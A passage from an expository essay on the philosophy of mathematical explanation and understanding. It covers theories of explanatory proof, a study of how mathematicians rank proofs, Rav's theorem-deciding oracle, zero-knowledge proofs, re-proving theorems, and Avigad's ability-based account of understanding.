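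Pairing works for evenly spaced sums and not much else. Induction works for those, for the sum of the first n squares, which is n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6, and for many theorems that are not about sums. If a proof's explanatory power depends on how many theorems its pattern can prove, then the inductive proof seems to explain more. Kitcher wrote in 1975, before he developed the theory, that a proof by induction explains its theorem. Anyone who shares Hanna's reaction to the example will think the theory gets this case wrong.

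Hafner and Mancosu found a much more extreme case in real algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations and inequalities define over the real numbers. Alfred Tarski had shown that a mechanical procedure can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the ordinary words of logic. If the question is when x² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution, for example, the procedure eliminates x and gives a condition equivalent to b² ≥ 4c. Every true statement of this sort can be proved by the same pattern of running the procedure and accepting its answer. It is hard to imagine a more economical way to organise the field, but as D'Alessandro reports, mathematicians reject the resulting proofs as unexplanatory.

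A defender of unification could follow Jamie Tappenden, who is sympathetic to the idea but says it should be assessed by whether the patterns are the right ones, for instance because they are deep or fruitful, rather than by how many there are. That would exclude Tarski's procedure. But depth would then replace economy as the criterion, and the defender would have to say what makes a pattern deep without appealing to its power to explain. Christopher Pincock also offers a counterexample in the opposite direction, in which mathematicians found an explanatory proof without systematising the field any better.

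### Lange's striking features

Lange proposes a different account, first in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014) and then in his later work on beauty. He starts with whatever strikes people about a theorem, such as the fact that 37 divides all the keypad numbers. He says a proof explains the theorem if it derives this feature from a similar feature of the problem. The feature is often a symmetry, but it can also be the unity or simplicity of a result.

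Lange illustrates the account with a coin problem. A machine picks a number p uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Somebody then makes a coin that lands heads with probability p and tosses it 2,000 times. The chance of exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2001, and so is the chance of any other number of heads from 0 to 2,000. A page of calculus proves this by averaging the chance over all values of p and integrating repeatedly until nearly everything cancels. The mathematician Paul Zeitz, who sketched this proof, says it doesn't really explain the answer.

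He prefers an argument with almost no calculation. In it, the same machine decides each toss by picking a new number, and the toss counts as heads if that number is less than p, which happens with probability p. There are now 2,001 random numbers, p and 2,000 others, and the number of heads is how many of the others are less than p. Since the machine picked all of them in the same way, p is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so every number of heads is equally likely. The result was striking because no outcome is more likely than any other, and the proof derives this from the fact that the machine picks every number in the same way.

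For the sum of the first n numbers, Lange's verdict depends on what the reader has noticed. One common proof deals with even and odd n separately. If n is even, the terms form n/2 pairs, each adding up to n + 1. If n is odd, there are (n − 1)/2 pairs and a middle term of (n + 1)/2 left over, and the total is

(n + 1)(n − 1)/2 + (n + 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2.

Most people would not at first find it remarkable that one formula covers both even and odd n, but after seeing two different calculations give the same formula, they may well wonder why. The proof with two rows explains this by showing that the terms balance around (n + 1)/2 in both cases, whether or not one of them equals that value.

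Some facts have no explanation on this account. The decimal expansion of e begins 2.718281828, and mathematicians regard the repetition of 1828 as a coincidence. The repetition can be proved from formulas for e, but the familiar ones have no particular connection to base ten. Lange also thinks that if a result has no striking feature, it makes no sense to ask for an explanation beyond a proof. His example is that the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 equals 4.

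D'Alessandro objects that a fact can look ordinary until somebody discovers a deep reason for it. Lange can reply, since he allows that a proof can itself draw attention to a feature nobody had noticed, as the proof with separate cases does. But if proofs can create the interest they then satisfy, it is hard to find any illuminating proof that would count against his account.

Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange's theory of explanation* accepts that brute calculation does not explain, but argues that a proof is explanatory because people can grasp it easily, not because it shares a symmetry with the theorem. The coin problem does not favor either view, because the symmetry argument is also much easier to grasp. The keypad is slightly better evidence for Lange, since the sixteen divisions are easy to follow but explain nothing. A critic could answer that following each division is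 different from grasping all sixteen as a whole.

### Does induction explain?

Philosophers had mostly relied on intuition about induction. Kitcher and Brown thought inductive proofs explain, while Hanna, Steiner, Hafner and Mancosu thought they usually don't. Lange mentions a few psychological studies in which students found such proofs wanting as explanations, but he hoped to settle the matter with an argument that assumes very little about what explanation is. Write P(n) for the claim that the formula holds for n. His argument is:

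1. If the inductive proof explains why P(n) holds for every n, then its base case, P(1), helps to explain this.
2. If P(1) helps to explain why P(n) holds for every n, then it helps to explain each of the other cases, including P(5).
3. The same theorem also has a proof that starts from P(5) and works upwards and downwards.
4. The two proofs differ only in where they start, so if one explains the theorem, the other does too. In that case P(5) helps to explain P(1).
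5. Explanations cannot run in a circle, so P(1) and P(5) cannot help to explain each other.

Conclusion: the inductive proof does not explain the theorem.

The proof in premise 3 starts from the base case 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 = 5 × 6/2. The upward step is the same as before. For the downward step, if the first k numbers add up to k(k + 1)/2, then taking away k leaves k(k − 1)/2, which is the formula for k − 1. Since almost any inductive proof has a counterpart like this, Lange concludes that inductive proofs in general do not explain.

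Lange supports premise 2 with an example from physics. If the law of electric force explains the strength of the field around every long charged wire, it also explains the strength at a distance of five centimetres from a particular wire. Premise 5 follows if no fact can explain itself and if A explains C whenever A explains B and B explains C.

Baker (2010), in *Mathematical induction and explanation*, argues against premise 4 but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. The proof from 5 has three parts while the ordinary proof has two, and Baker gives reasons to think this difference affects how well each explains. Mathematicians complained that the proof of the four-colour theorem went through thousands of cases. Someone could also prove that every even number from 4 to 198 is the sum of two primes by checking all 98 of them, but this would not explain why the claim is true. If splitting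 a theorem into more cases makes a proof explain less, the ordinary inductive proof might explain while the proof from 5 does not. Baker admits that this difference is only one of degree, and that any cut-off between two parts and three would look arbitrary.

Baker therefore adds a point about minimality. Every inductive proof needs a base case and an upward step. The ordinary proof has only these, and he shows that no other version does, because starting anywhere else or moving in larger jumps requires an extra part. He compares the downward step to a magic spell cast on water before salt dissolves in it. The spell is irrelevant, so it does not belong in the explanation. The comparison is not very close, though, because the salt would have dissolved without the spell, whereas the proof from 5 would leave cases 1 to 4 unproved without the downward step. The step is superfluous only in that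 a different proof does not need it.

Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2013) agree that intuition is a poor guide here but argue that Lange needs more principles than he admits. Lange grants that his argument would fail if the number 1 were prior to the others, for instance because every other number is somehow made up of ones. He finds this dubious but does not argue against it. The idea is close to what Brown meant when he said that the passage from n to n + 1 characterises the natural numbers better than anything else. So Lange's argument does not entirely avoid the dispute about intuitions, since someone who thinks of 5 as what one reaches by starting at 1 and adding 1 four times has a reason to treat P(1) as special.

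Lange's later account places induction somewhere between a proof that explains and one that explains nothing. His example is that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6. An inductive proof checks 1 × 2 × 3 and then shows that divisibility passes from each product to the next. A better proof uses the fact that at least one of any three consecutive numbers is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. It treats all the cases alike, whereas the inductive proof treats the first case differently from the rest. Lange's intermediate view of induction is more plausible than his earlier one, but it fits awkwardly with his earlier argument. If the base case cannot help to explain the rest without circularity, it is hard to see how the proof could explain even partly. The base case is less of a problem if only the inductive step explains. Lange suggested in 2009 that an argument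 of this kind might explain why the formula holds either for every number or for none.

### Doubts about explanatory proofs

Michael Resnik and David Kushner (1987) doubt that any proof explains, unless explaining just means giving people information that bears on their interests at the time. They also claim that mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining anything. Mark Zelcer (2013) makes the same claim and argues that the word "explanation" means something different in science. Scientific explanations accompany predictions, reduce surprise and add to scientific knowledge, and presumably every natural fact has one. He says none of this is true in mathematics, where truths are necessary and so cannot surprise anybody. He thinks mathematicians who call a proof explanatory may be praising only its style, because it communicates clearly or satisfies the reader.

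Some of these points are weak. For example, the coin result is necessary, yet it surprises most people. Erik Weber and Joachim Frans reply that many theories of scientific explanation do not require prediction or a reduction in surprise, and do not imply that everything has an explanation. D'Alessandro adds that mathematical and scientific explanation could differ and still be two kinds of the same thing.

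Mejía Ramos and colleagues report an earlier study in which they counted how often mathematicians talk about explanation. They searched for explanatory language in all the papers uploaded to a large preprint server between January and August 2009. Mathematicians did describe themselves or their work as explaining mathematics, but they used such language about half as often as physicists did in their papers, or as people do in everyday English. So Resnik and Kushner exaggerated, and so did philosophers who said that mathematicians talk this way constantly. Word counts cannot show how much explanation matters to mathematicians, or whether they mean by it what Steiner or Lange means.

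D'Alessandro thinks mathematicians' actions show that explanation matters. In 2015, an online collaboration set out to explain why a certain infinite sum cancels to zero. He says the people behind it already knew the result, but according to the project description, calculations only made the cancellation appear to hold, so they lacked a proof as well as an explanation. His better evidence comes from the number theorist Fernando Gouvêa, who points out that mathematicians publish new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, and says they are looking for understanding. Even then, they need not be looking for an explanation in particular. Avigad (2026) notes in *Mathematical Understanding* that people also assess proofs for simplicity, generality and depth.

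#### Explanation without proof

D'Alessandro's own doubt about the debate is that philosophers have concentrated too much on proofs. Complex numbers, for example, have the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The equation z² − 2z + 2 = 0 has the solutions 1 + i and 1 − i, while z³ + 6z − 20 = 0 has the solutions 2, −1 + 3i and −1 − 3i. The solutions involving i come in matching pairs in both equations, and what explains this is a theorem that they do so for every polynomial with real coefficients.

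Lange, who gives this example, thinks that a theorem explains its instances only if it has a proof that treats them all alike. This theorem has such a proof, because i and −i have the same definition, a number whose square is −1, so whatever the rules of arithmetic imply about one also holds for the other. D'Alessandro thinks that a theorem can explain independently of its proof. He observes that mathematicians sometimes say an unproved statement would explain something if it were true, even when nobody has any idea what a proof would look like.

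The disagreement matters for theorems that people have certified but do not understand. If D'Alessandro is right, such a theorem could explain other facts as soon as people know it is true. On Lange's view, people would also need some reason to think that a unified proof exists, because a machine might have certified the theorem by checking thousands of unrelated cases.

### How mathematicians judge proofs

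Most of the philosophical debate depends on each writer's own sense of which proofs explain. Mejía Ramos and colleagues instead asked 38 research mathematicians, 16 at the University of Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University, to compare nine proofs from Philip Ording's book *99 Variations on a Proof*. All nine prove the same unremarkable proposition: if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Each mathematician saw twenty pairs of proofs and chose the one in each pair that better explained why the proposition holds, which gave 760 judgements in total. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of ratings because people are more consistent when they compare two things, such as the temperatures of two rooms, than when they estimate a value for each.

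They then gave each proof a score β, chosen so that the chance of a mathematician preferring proof i to proof j is

e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

Only the differences between scores have any meaning. These were the results:

| Proof | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Rearranges and factorises the equation, in ordinary prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 and solves for y | 1.01 |
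| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the two sides differ if x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Gives the elementary argument in much more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Expands the cubic as a Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box with sides x − 1, x − 1 and x − 4 | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Locates the solutions numerically by computer | −2.70 |

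To measure agreement, the researchers randomly divided the mathematicians into two halves, scored the proofs separately for each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. Over repeated divisions, the average correlation was 0.947, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation between the Auckland and Rutgers scores was 0.909. These figures compare groups, so individual mathematicians may have differed more than the groups did. Even so, correlations this high would be unlikely if judgements about explanation were just personal taste.

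It is less clear what the mathematicians were agreeing about. The elementary and two-column proofs give the same argument, but their scores are 1.70 apart, so a mathematician would prefer the elementary version about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers had asked participants to think about which argument best explains the proposition and to ignore how a particular audience might receive it. They suspect that the extra detail in the two-column version hindered expert readers. Steiner, Kitcher and Lange all look for explanation in the argument, so their theories seem to imply that both versions are equally explanatory.

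The result fits better with a proposal by Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, two of the researchers, that a proof explains when it produces understanding in a reader. It also fits Zelcer's suspicion that mathematicians are praising style. A philosopher who thinks explanation is a property of the argument could reply that the participants confused explanation with clarity, but could not then cite mathematicians' agreement as evidence for a theory of explanation.

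The study also bears on Lange's claim that once an unremarkable result is proved, nothing is left to explain. Nothing about this cubic equation needs explaining, but the mathematicians ranked its proofs consistently. Lange could say that they ranked them for some virtue other than explanation, such as brevity, since they had to choose one proof from every pair. The scores give little support to the old complaint about proof by contradiction, or to the common opinion that pictures explain especially well. But the study used only one proof of each type, and it is debatable whether the visual one was a proof at all.

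By contrast, mathematicians in Inglis and Aberdein's survey disagreed about a single proof, but that survey did not include the word "explanatory". Their earlier survey, which did, asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had read recently and say how well each of 80 adjectives described it. Those who called their proof explanatory also tended to call it useful and precise, but not intricate. "Explanatory" was not in the cluster of words such as "striking" and "ingenious", which is mild evidence against Lange's suggestion that whatever makes a proof explanatory also makes it beautiful. Because each person had a different proof in mind, the survey does not show whether two people would call the same proof explanatory.

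The nine proofs in the comparison study were very easy, and every participant knew the algebra. If a proof explains by giving readers understanding, mathematicians should agree less about which proofs are explanatory in specialised fields, where some of them know much more than others. The researchers propose testing this and using the same method on proofs by induction.

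## Thought experiments that separate knowing a theorem from understanding it

Thurston had no good example of people being certain a theorem was true with no idea why. Two hypothetical examples are a machine that settles every conjecture and a cryptographic procedure that convinces people a theorem is true while hiding the proof. Mathematicians habitually re-prove known theorems, which gives some evidence of what they want once they are certain.

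### Rav's machine

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Yehuda Rav imagines a computer called PYTHIAGORA that instantly tells a mathematician whether any conjecture is true or false. No such computer is possible, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide every statement even about whole numbers. Rav only asks what would happen to mathematics if one existed.

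If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians could stop writing them once a machine could decide which statements are true. Rav thinks stopping would stunt mathematics, because proofs contain the methods, concepts and strategies that people use to solve problems, while a theorem only summarises the result. According to a zbMATH review of his paper, Rav sees proofs as the main store of mathematical knowledge and theorems as tags for finding one's way around it.

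Hanna and Barbeau (2010), in *Proofs as Bearers of Mathematical Knowledge*, give a school example. The solutions of ax² + bx + c = 0 are (−b ± √(b² − 4ac))/2a. PYTHIAGORA would confirm this formula, but the usual proof also teaches a trick called completing the square, in which one adds a term to make a perfect square and then subtracts it again. A student who knows the trick can use it on x⁴ + 4, which does not look as if it factorises. Adding and subtracting 4x² gives

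x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2)² − (2x)² = (x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2).

Rav's own example is the Goldbach conjecture of 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. One way to attack it is with a sieve. For 100, the sieve starts with the numbers from 1 to 99 and removes every n for which n or 100 − n is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. This leaves 11, 17, 29, 41 and 47, and their partners 89, 83, 71, 59 and 53. They are all prime, because a composite number below 100 must have a prime factor of 7 or less. Each pair therefore gives 100 as a sum of two primes, such as 11 + 89.

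To prove the conjecture this way, somebody would have to show that at least one number survives for every large even N. But a large N means many primes to sift by, and the small errors in estimating how many numbers each prime removes can add up to more than the estimated number of survivors. Around 1920, the Norwegian mathematician Viggo Brun controlled the errors by sifting only by primes up to about the tenth root of N. Every prime factor of a survivor is larger than this limit, so a survivor cannot have ten of them, since their product would exceed N. Brun therefore proved that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of two numbers with at most nine prime factors each. Replacing N − n with n + 2 in the sieve gives a proof that n and n + 2 both have at most nine prime factors for infinitely many n.

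If PYTHIAGORA had confirmed the Goldbach conjecture in 1742, Brun's theorem about large even numbers would have followed in one line, since a prime has only one prime factor. Nobody would have needed a sieve to prove it. But the example doesn't quite support Rav's case, because the conjecture was still unproved when he wrote, and the sieve came from failed attempts to prove it. Rav accepts this and holds that even faulty proofs are a source of new concepts. In that case, the example shows the value of looking for a proof, which Jaffe and Quinn had already granted.

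Rav's other example is the continuum hypothesis, which states that every infinite set of real numbers can be matched one to one with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers. Hanna and Barbeau report that attempts to prove it led to developments in topology and to tools that Kurt Gödel used. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. A mathematician who had only PYTHIAGORA's answer "true" would not know this unless someone also asked the machine about the axioms.

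### Azzouni's reply

Rav also argues that ordinary proofs differ so much from formal ones that formal logic has little to do with how people write and check them. According to Brendan Larvor in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, Rav's reason is that ordinary proofs depend on "topic-specific moves" that logicians cannot recast in formal logic without losing something. Completing the square is one such move, since no general rule of logic suggests it.

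The philosopher Jody Azzouni replied in 2004 that a valid informal proof indicates that a formal proof exists, but is not itself a formal proof written informally. This would explain why mathematicians agree so readily about which informal proofs are correct.

Azzouni's idea that mathematicians agree because informal proofs indicate formal ones faces two difficulties. First, hardly any of these formal proofs have been written, and a proof that doesn't exist cannot cause mathematicians to agree. Azzouni came to think that his view required mathematicians to be responding, without realising it, to these unwritten proofs. In 2009 he dropped the idea of indication and began to describe packages of inference specific to each topic, which sound rather like Rav's moves. Second, Larvor (2016), in *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain how mathematicians' proofs secure mathematical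 knowledge*, raises a regress against the related view that an informal proof is a recipe for a formal one. On that view, the informal proof has to establish that a suitable formal proof exists. But that is itself a mathematical conclusion, and the view does not explain how an informal proof could establish it.

Software provides some support for Azzouni's view. In *Interpreting Naproche*, Carl and Koepke describe a program that turns simple natural-language proofs into formal ones, and identify many ways in which the wording indicates the formal steps. But these proofs are simple, and Rav was thinking of research mathematics.

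Even if Azzouni's original view is right, it does little to answer the argument about PYTHIAGORA. His view is about what makes an informal proof correct, while the thought experiment is meant to show that people want more from a proof than correctness. Someone could agree with Azzouni that correctness depends on formal proofs and also agree with Rav that mathematicians would miss the methods that proofs contain.

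### What people could do with an oracle

A more direct reply is that people with PYTHIAGORA could still look for explanations, and would have more time to do so. The machine would take over only verification, the first of de Villiers's six functions of proof. Mathematicians would no longer spend years on false conjectures. They could test a step before building on it, or remove an assumption from a theorem and see whether it still held. In the keypad example, the machine would confirm the rule about evenly spaced digits, but somebody would have to think of the rule first.

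They could even get proofs out of it by asking whether a conjecture has a formal proof of a million characters or fewer, then whether any such proof begins with a character from the first half of the alphabet, and so on until they had fixed every character. With an alphabet of 128 characters, this takes seven questions per character, or about seven million in total. They would then have a complete formal proof, but it might explain nothing.

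So the machine would not prevent anyone from understanding mathematics. Rav's worry has to be that people would lose the motive to develop methods such as Brun's, because they develop them while trying to settle something they do not know. Thurston's story about foliations partly supports this, since people left that field once they thought he was settling all its questions. Tarski's procedure does not test the worry, even though it is a PYTHIAGORA for a limited class of statements about real numbers and geometers have kept proving theorems. It is too slow for most interesting cases, so they have never been able to depend on it.

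In *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (2026), Ali Enayat, a logician at Gothenburg, uses Rav's machine to think about AI. He finds the machine technologically modest by current standards because it gives only verdicts, while AI systems now also supply proofs. He therefore asks what happens to mathematics when a machine also provides proofs on demand. He accepts that people may learn new methods from such proofs, but thinks it more likely that certified proofs will multiply while understanding lags behind. He calls the essay speculative, and it is better read as a worry than as a forecast, since it contains no measurements.

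The change of question matters because a proof contains more than a verdict does. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) claim in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a machine-verified proof nobody can read transmits a single bit, verified or not verified. That is true of PYTHIAGORA's answer, but a formal proof also lists every step and every earlier theorem it uses. Someone may later be able to extract an idea from it, however unpleasant the work. Cryptography provides a real example of the single bit.

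### Convincing someone without showing the proof

In 1535, Niccolò Tartaglia won a contest by solving thirty problems that led to cubic equations while keeping his method secret. Anyone could check his answers, but they might have given a clever rival a hint. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985), Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff asked whether one person could convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They called a procedure that does this a zero-knowledge proof. In it, a prover who knows a secret answers random questions from a verifier who does not trust the prover.

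Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson gave the standard example in *Proofs that Yield Nothing but Their Validity* (1986). A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines called edges. A three-colouring gives each point one of three colours so that the two ends of every edge have different colours. Finding one for a large graph can be extremely hard. Suppose the prover has a three-colouring of a graph with 100 edges and wants to convince the verifier that it exists. They repeat the following round:

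1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that all the red points might become blue, all the blue ones green, and all the green ones red.
2. The prover writes the new colour of each point on a slip of paper and locks each slip in its own box.
3. The verifier picks an edge at random.
4. The prover unlocks the two boxes at the ends of that edge, and the verifier checks that they contain two different colours out of the three.

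If the graph has no three-colouring, then whatever the prover puts in the boxes, at least one edge fails the check. The verifier picks a failing edge with probability at least 1/100, so a cheating prover survives one round with probability at most 0.99. The verifier picks independently each round, so the chance of surviving 2,000 rounds is at most 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion.

The verifier learns nothing about the colouring, because the prover shuffles the colours before every round. In each round the verifier sees only two different colours, and each of the six possible ordered pairs is equally likely. If the prover kept the same colours throughout, the verifier could assemble the whole colouring edge by edge.

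This works for theorems because a computer can translate the claim "this formal statement has a formal proof of at most n characters" into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the claim is true. It can also turn the proof into a colouring of that graph. The graph would be much bigger, and bigger graphs need more rounds. A graph with a million edges would need about 20 million rounds to reduce the error to 2 in a billion. Manuel Blum devised a similar protocol based on a different graph problem, and the title of his 1986 paper, *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, gives a reason for wanting one.

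#### What "zero knowledge" means

A procedure is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of the exchange without help from anyone who knows the secret. More exactly, for every efficient strategy the verifier might use, some efficient program must be able to produce fake records of the exchange that no efficient test can tell from real ones. For three-colouring, the program guesses which edge the verifier will pick, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends and puts anything in the others. If the guess is wrong, the program discards the attempt and tries again. With 100 edges, this takes about 100 attempts per round. Because the verifier could have generated such a record without help, the record contains no useful information about the colouring.

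The record convinces the verifier even though anyone could fake it, because the verifier picked the edges after the prover locked the boxes and so knows that the prover could not throw away a bad round. Someone who sees only the record does not know this and has no reason to believe the theorem.

In practice, encryption replaces the boxes. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had to assume that secure encryption is possible, and later cryptographers showed that any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, is enough. In their version, the assumption is needed only to protect the secret. A verifier with unlimited computing power could decrypt everything, but even a prover with that much power could not change a colour after encrypting it. Other versions protect the secret unconditionally, but a sufficiently powerful prover could cheat, so the verifier's confidence in the theorem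 depends on the assumption.

#### Does this count as a proof?

An error of 2 in a billion is far smaller than the rough estimate of errors in published proofs that de Villiers repeats. But it is a limit on how often a prover would succeed in cheating, not the probability that the theorem is false. The verifier can make this limit as small as desired by adding rounds.

Even with extra rounds, the exchange would still differ from a mathematical proof. A proof depends only on its axioms, but the verifier's argument also assumes that the prover could not predict which edges the verifier would pick. Anyone who was not there has to take that assumption on trust, whereas mathematicians normally expect a proof to convince people who never met its author. The exchange is therefore more accurately called a certificate that a proof exists than a proof of the theorem. As a certificate, it is better than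 an answer from PYTHIAGORA, whose owner has to trust the machine.

The exchange also separates certification from understanding more cleanly than any example from mathematical practice. The verifier cannot explain, adapt or reuse the hidden proof, and under the cryptographic assumption the exchange does not help them do so. But the separation holds only for the verifier, since the prover has the proof and may understand it. The exchange also does not show whether mathematicians would rather have certification or understanding.

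### Proving theorems again

Mathematicians often face a small version of Rav's situation, because they already know that a theorem is true and can decide whether to prove it again. They often do. The blog post *Re-proving theorems, and the trouble with incorrect proofs of true statements* (2013) concludes that they are interested mostly in proofs, and Dawson (2000), in *Why Do We Re-Prove Theorems?*, suggests that the practice may count as evidence for Rav. John Dawson, a historian of logic, later listed eight motives, which Hanna and Barbeau report:

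- to fill gaps in an earlier proof;
- to give a simpler or clearer argument;
- to show how powerful a method is;
- to reconstruct or justify how mathematicians reasoned in the past;
- to extend or generalise the theorem;
- to find a new route to it;
- to keep the method pure, for instance by avoiding ideas foreign to the theorem's subject;
- to confirm the theorem, as scientists confirm a result with a different experiment.

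Filling gaps and confirming a theorem are forms of certification. If two proofs each had an even chance of containing a serious error, and the errors were independent, there would be a one in four chance that both were wrong. But independence is much less certain here than in the colouring protocol, where the verifier's random choices guarantee it. For example, people who already believe a theorem may read a new proof of it less critically.

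A new proof can also remove an unproved assumption. In 1923, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood showed that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, but they had to assume a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Ivan Vinogradov proved the result without that assumption in 1937. His proof introduced new methods, but even a reader who cared only about certification would have wanted it, because it was the first to establish the theorem unconditionally.

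Purity can conflict with understanding. The prime number theorem says that the number of primes up to x is approximately x divided by its natural logarithm. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved it in 1896 using complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers. About half a century later, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof that is "elementary" only in the sense that it avoids complex analysis. Many mathematicians find it harder to follow and less revealing than the 1896 approach, and they admired it largely because they had doubted that such a proof was possible. DeMillo and Lipton are therefore generous in citing it as an illuminating second proof.

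Quadratic reciprocity is better evidence for Rav. For two different odd primes p and q, it relates whether p leaves the same remainder as some square on division by q to whether q leaves the same remainder as some square on division by p. The two answers differ if both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, and agree otherwise. For 5 and 11, both answers are yes, since 4² = 16 leaves remainder 5 on division by 11, and 11 leaves the same remainder as 1² on division by 5. For 3 and 7, the answers differ. Squares leave only the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 4 on division by 7, so the answer for 3 is no, but 7 leaves the same remainder as 1² on division by 3.

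Gauss found the first complete proof of quadratic reciprocity in 1796 and eventually produced eight. Franz Lemmermeyer, who writes on the history of number theory, has listed more than 200 by many authors. Nobody needs 200 proofs to be sure the theorem is true, so certification cannot explain most of them. The exact number is less informative than it seems, because where one proof ends and another begins depends on context, as Wagner (2026) argues in *This proof which is not one*. Even for 1 + 2 + ... + n, it is debatable whether the two rows of numbers and the rectangle of counters are one proof or two. Some of the 200 may also have been written more for the pleasure of proving a famous theorem than for anything they add.

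Gauss said he looked for new proofs of quadratic reciprocity because he wanted one that would extend to cubes and fourth powers. His first proof, a long induction with many cases, did not. In a later proof, for odd primes p and q, he wrote the square root of p or −p as a sum of complex numbers whose pth power is 1, now called a Gauss sum, and worked out the qth power of that sum in two ways. Mathematicians later used similar sums to prove the corresponding law for cubes.

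That fits Rav's claim that proofs contain methods, but it does not show that Gauss wanted an explanation of the theorem he already had. Hanna and Barbeau quote the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who says people should judge the proof of an outstanding conjecture by how far it enlarges their toolbox, not by its explanatory power. Someone who can adapt a method to cubes understands the proof in the sense that they can reuse its ideas, but Gauss sought that understanding because he wanted more theorems.

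## What it is to understand a proof, and how that can be tested

Gauss extended the ideas of one of his proofs of quadratic reciprocity, but a reader could check every line of that proof and have no idea how to extend its ideas. Gauss and this reader differ in what they can do with the same proof, whereas theories of explanatory proof compare different proofs.

A small example from Avigad shows how little a reader can get from checking each step. The Greek mathematician Diophantus noticed that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 7² + 4². To prove that this always happens, multiply out (a² + b²)(c² + d²), subtract 2abcd, add it back and regroup:

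(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who knows school algebra can check this, but the 2abcd seems arbitrary. Complex numbers explain it. The product of a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, so the two squares on the right come from the two parts of that product. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that most people want to know both whether the steps of a proof are correct and why they come in one order rather than another, and that they do not think they have understood the proof while the order seems arbitrary.

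### The square root of 2

Steiner's proof that √2 is irrational counted how often 2 divides each side of an equation. The standard textbook proof goes like this:

1. Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers and the fraction is in lowest terms.
2. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even.
3. So a is even, because the square of an odd number is odd. Write a = 2c.
4. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c² and b² is even.
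5. So b is even, for the same reason as in step 3.
6. Since 2 divides both a and b, the fraction is not in lowest terms, which contradicts step 1.

To follow the steps, a reader must be able to justify each one. Step 3, for example, holds because (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. To see the plan, the reader must understand that step 1 specifies lowest terms because the aim is to show that a and b share a factor. A reader who misses this may agree to all six steps and think that the phrase "lowest terms" is there for tidiness.

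Using the method elsewhere is harder still. With 3 in place of 2, step 3 becomes the claim that if 3 divides a², it divides a. This is true, because a number that leaves remainder 1 or 2 on division by 3 has a square that leaves remainder 1. The other steps carry over, so √3 is irrational. With 4, the proof must fail, because √4 is 2, which is rational. It fails at step 3, since 4 divides 2² but not 2.

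The number 12 is a better test, because a reader cannot pass it by remembering the answer for 4. Step 3 fails again, since 12 divides 6² but not 6. Yet √12 is irrational, because it equals 2√3. Someone who concludes that √12 must be rational has wrongly assumed that a theorem is false if a proof of it fails. Step 3 works for 6, which is not prime either, because if 6 divides a² then 2 and 3 both divide a. The step holds exactly when no prime divides the number more than once. A reader who can work that out understands the proof better than one who can only handle 3 and 4.

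### Understanding as a set of abilities

Avigad thinks that understanding mathematics consists in having abilities like these. A teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. In 2008 he listed eleven abilities that people may have in mind when they say that someone understands a proof. They include answering a sceptic's challenges, outlining the argument, picking out its key points, explaining why a step is natural and suggesting generalisations. Another is saying where the proof needs each hypothesis and giving counterexamples that show what goes wrong without it. The question about √4 calls for this ability.

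These abilities depend on one another. For example, nobody can add multi-digit numbers without being able to add single digits and keep track of place value. Avigad wants philosophers to describe such dependencies precisely and leave to other researchers the question of how a brain or a computer produces the abilities. His account therefore covers neural networks and communities as well as individual people.

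Researchers in mathematics education often object that abilities are only outward signs of understanding. A student might memorise that the proof fails for 4 because 4 divides 2² but not 2, and so answer correctly without understanding anything. Avigad replies that a sufficiently rich description of abilities can explain what people do as well as record it. The memorised answer is also a weak counterexample, because the student has learned one answer and lacks the ability to find the step that fails. The question about 12 would reveal this. But an examiner can ask only a limited number of questions, so a good score is inconclusive evidence of the ability.

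It is also unclear which abilities belong on the list, and Avigad ended it with "and so on". One item is calculating a quantity whose existence the theorem guarantees, but a strong mathematician might do that by a different method without having read the proof.

### Understanding as reconstructing a plan

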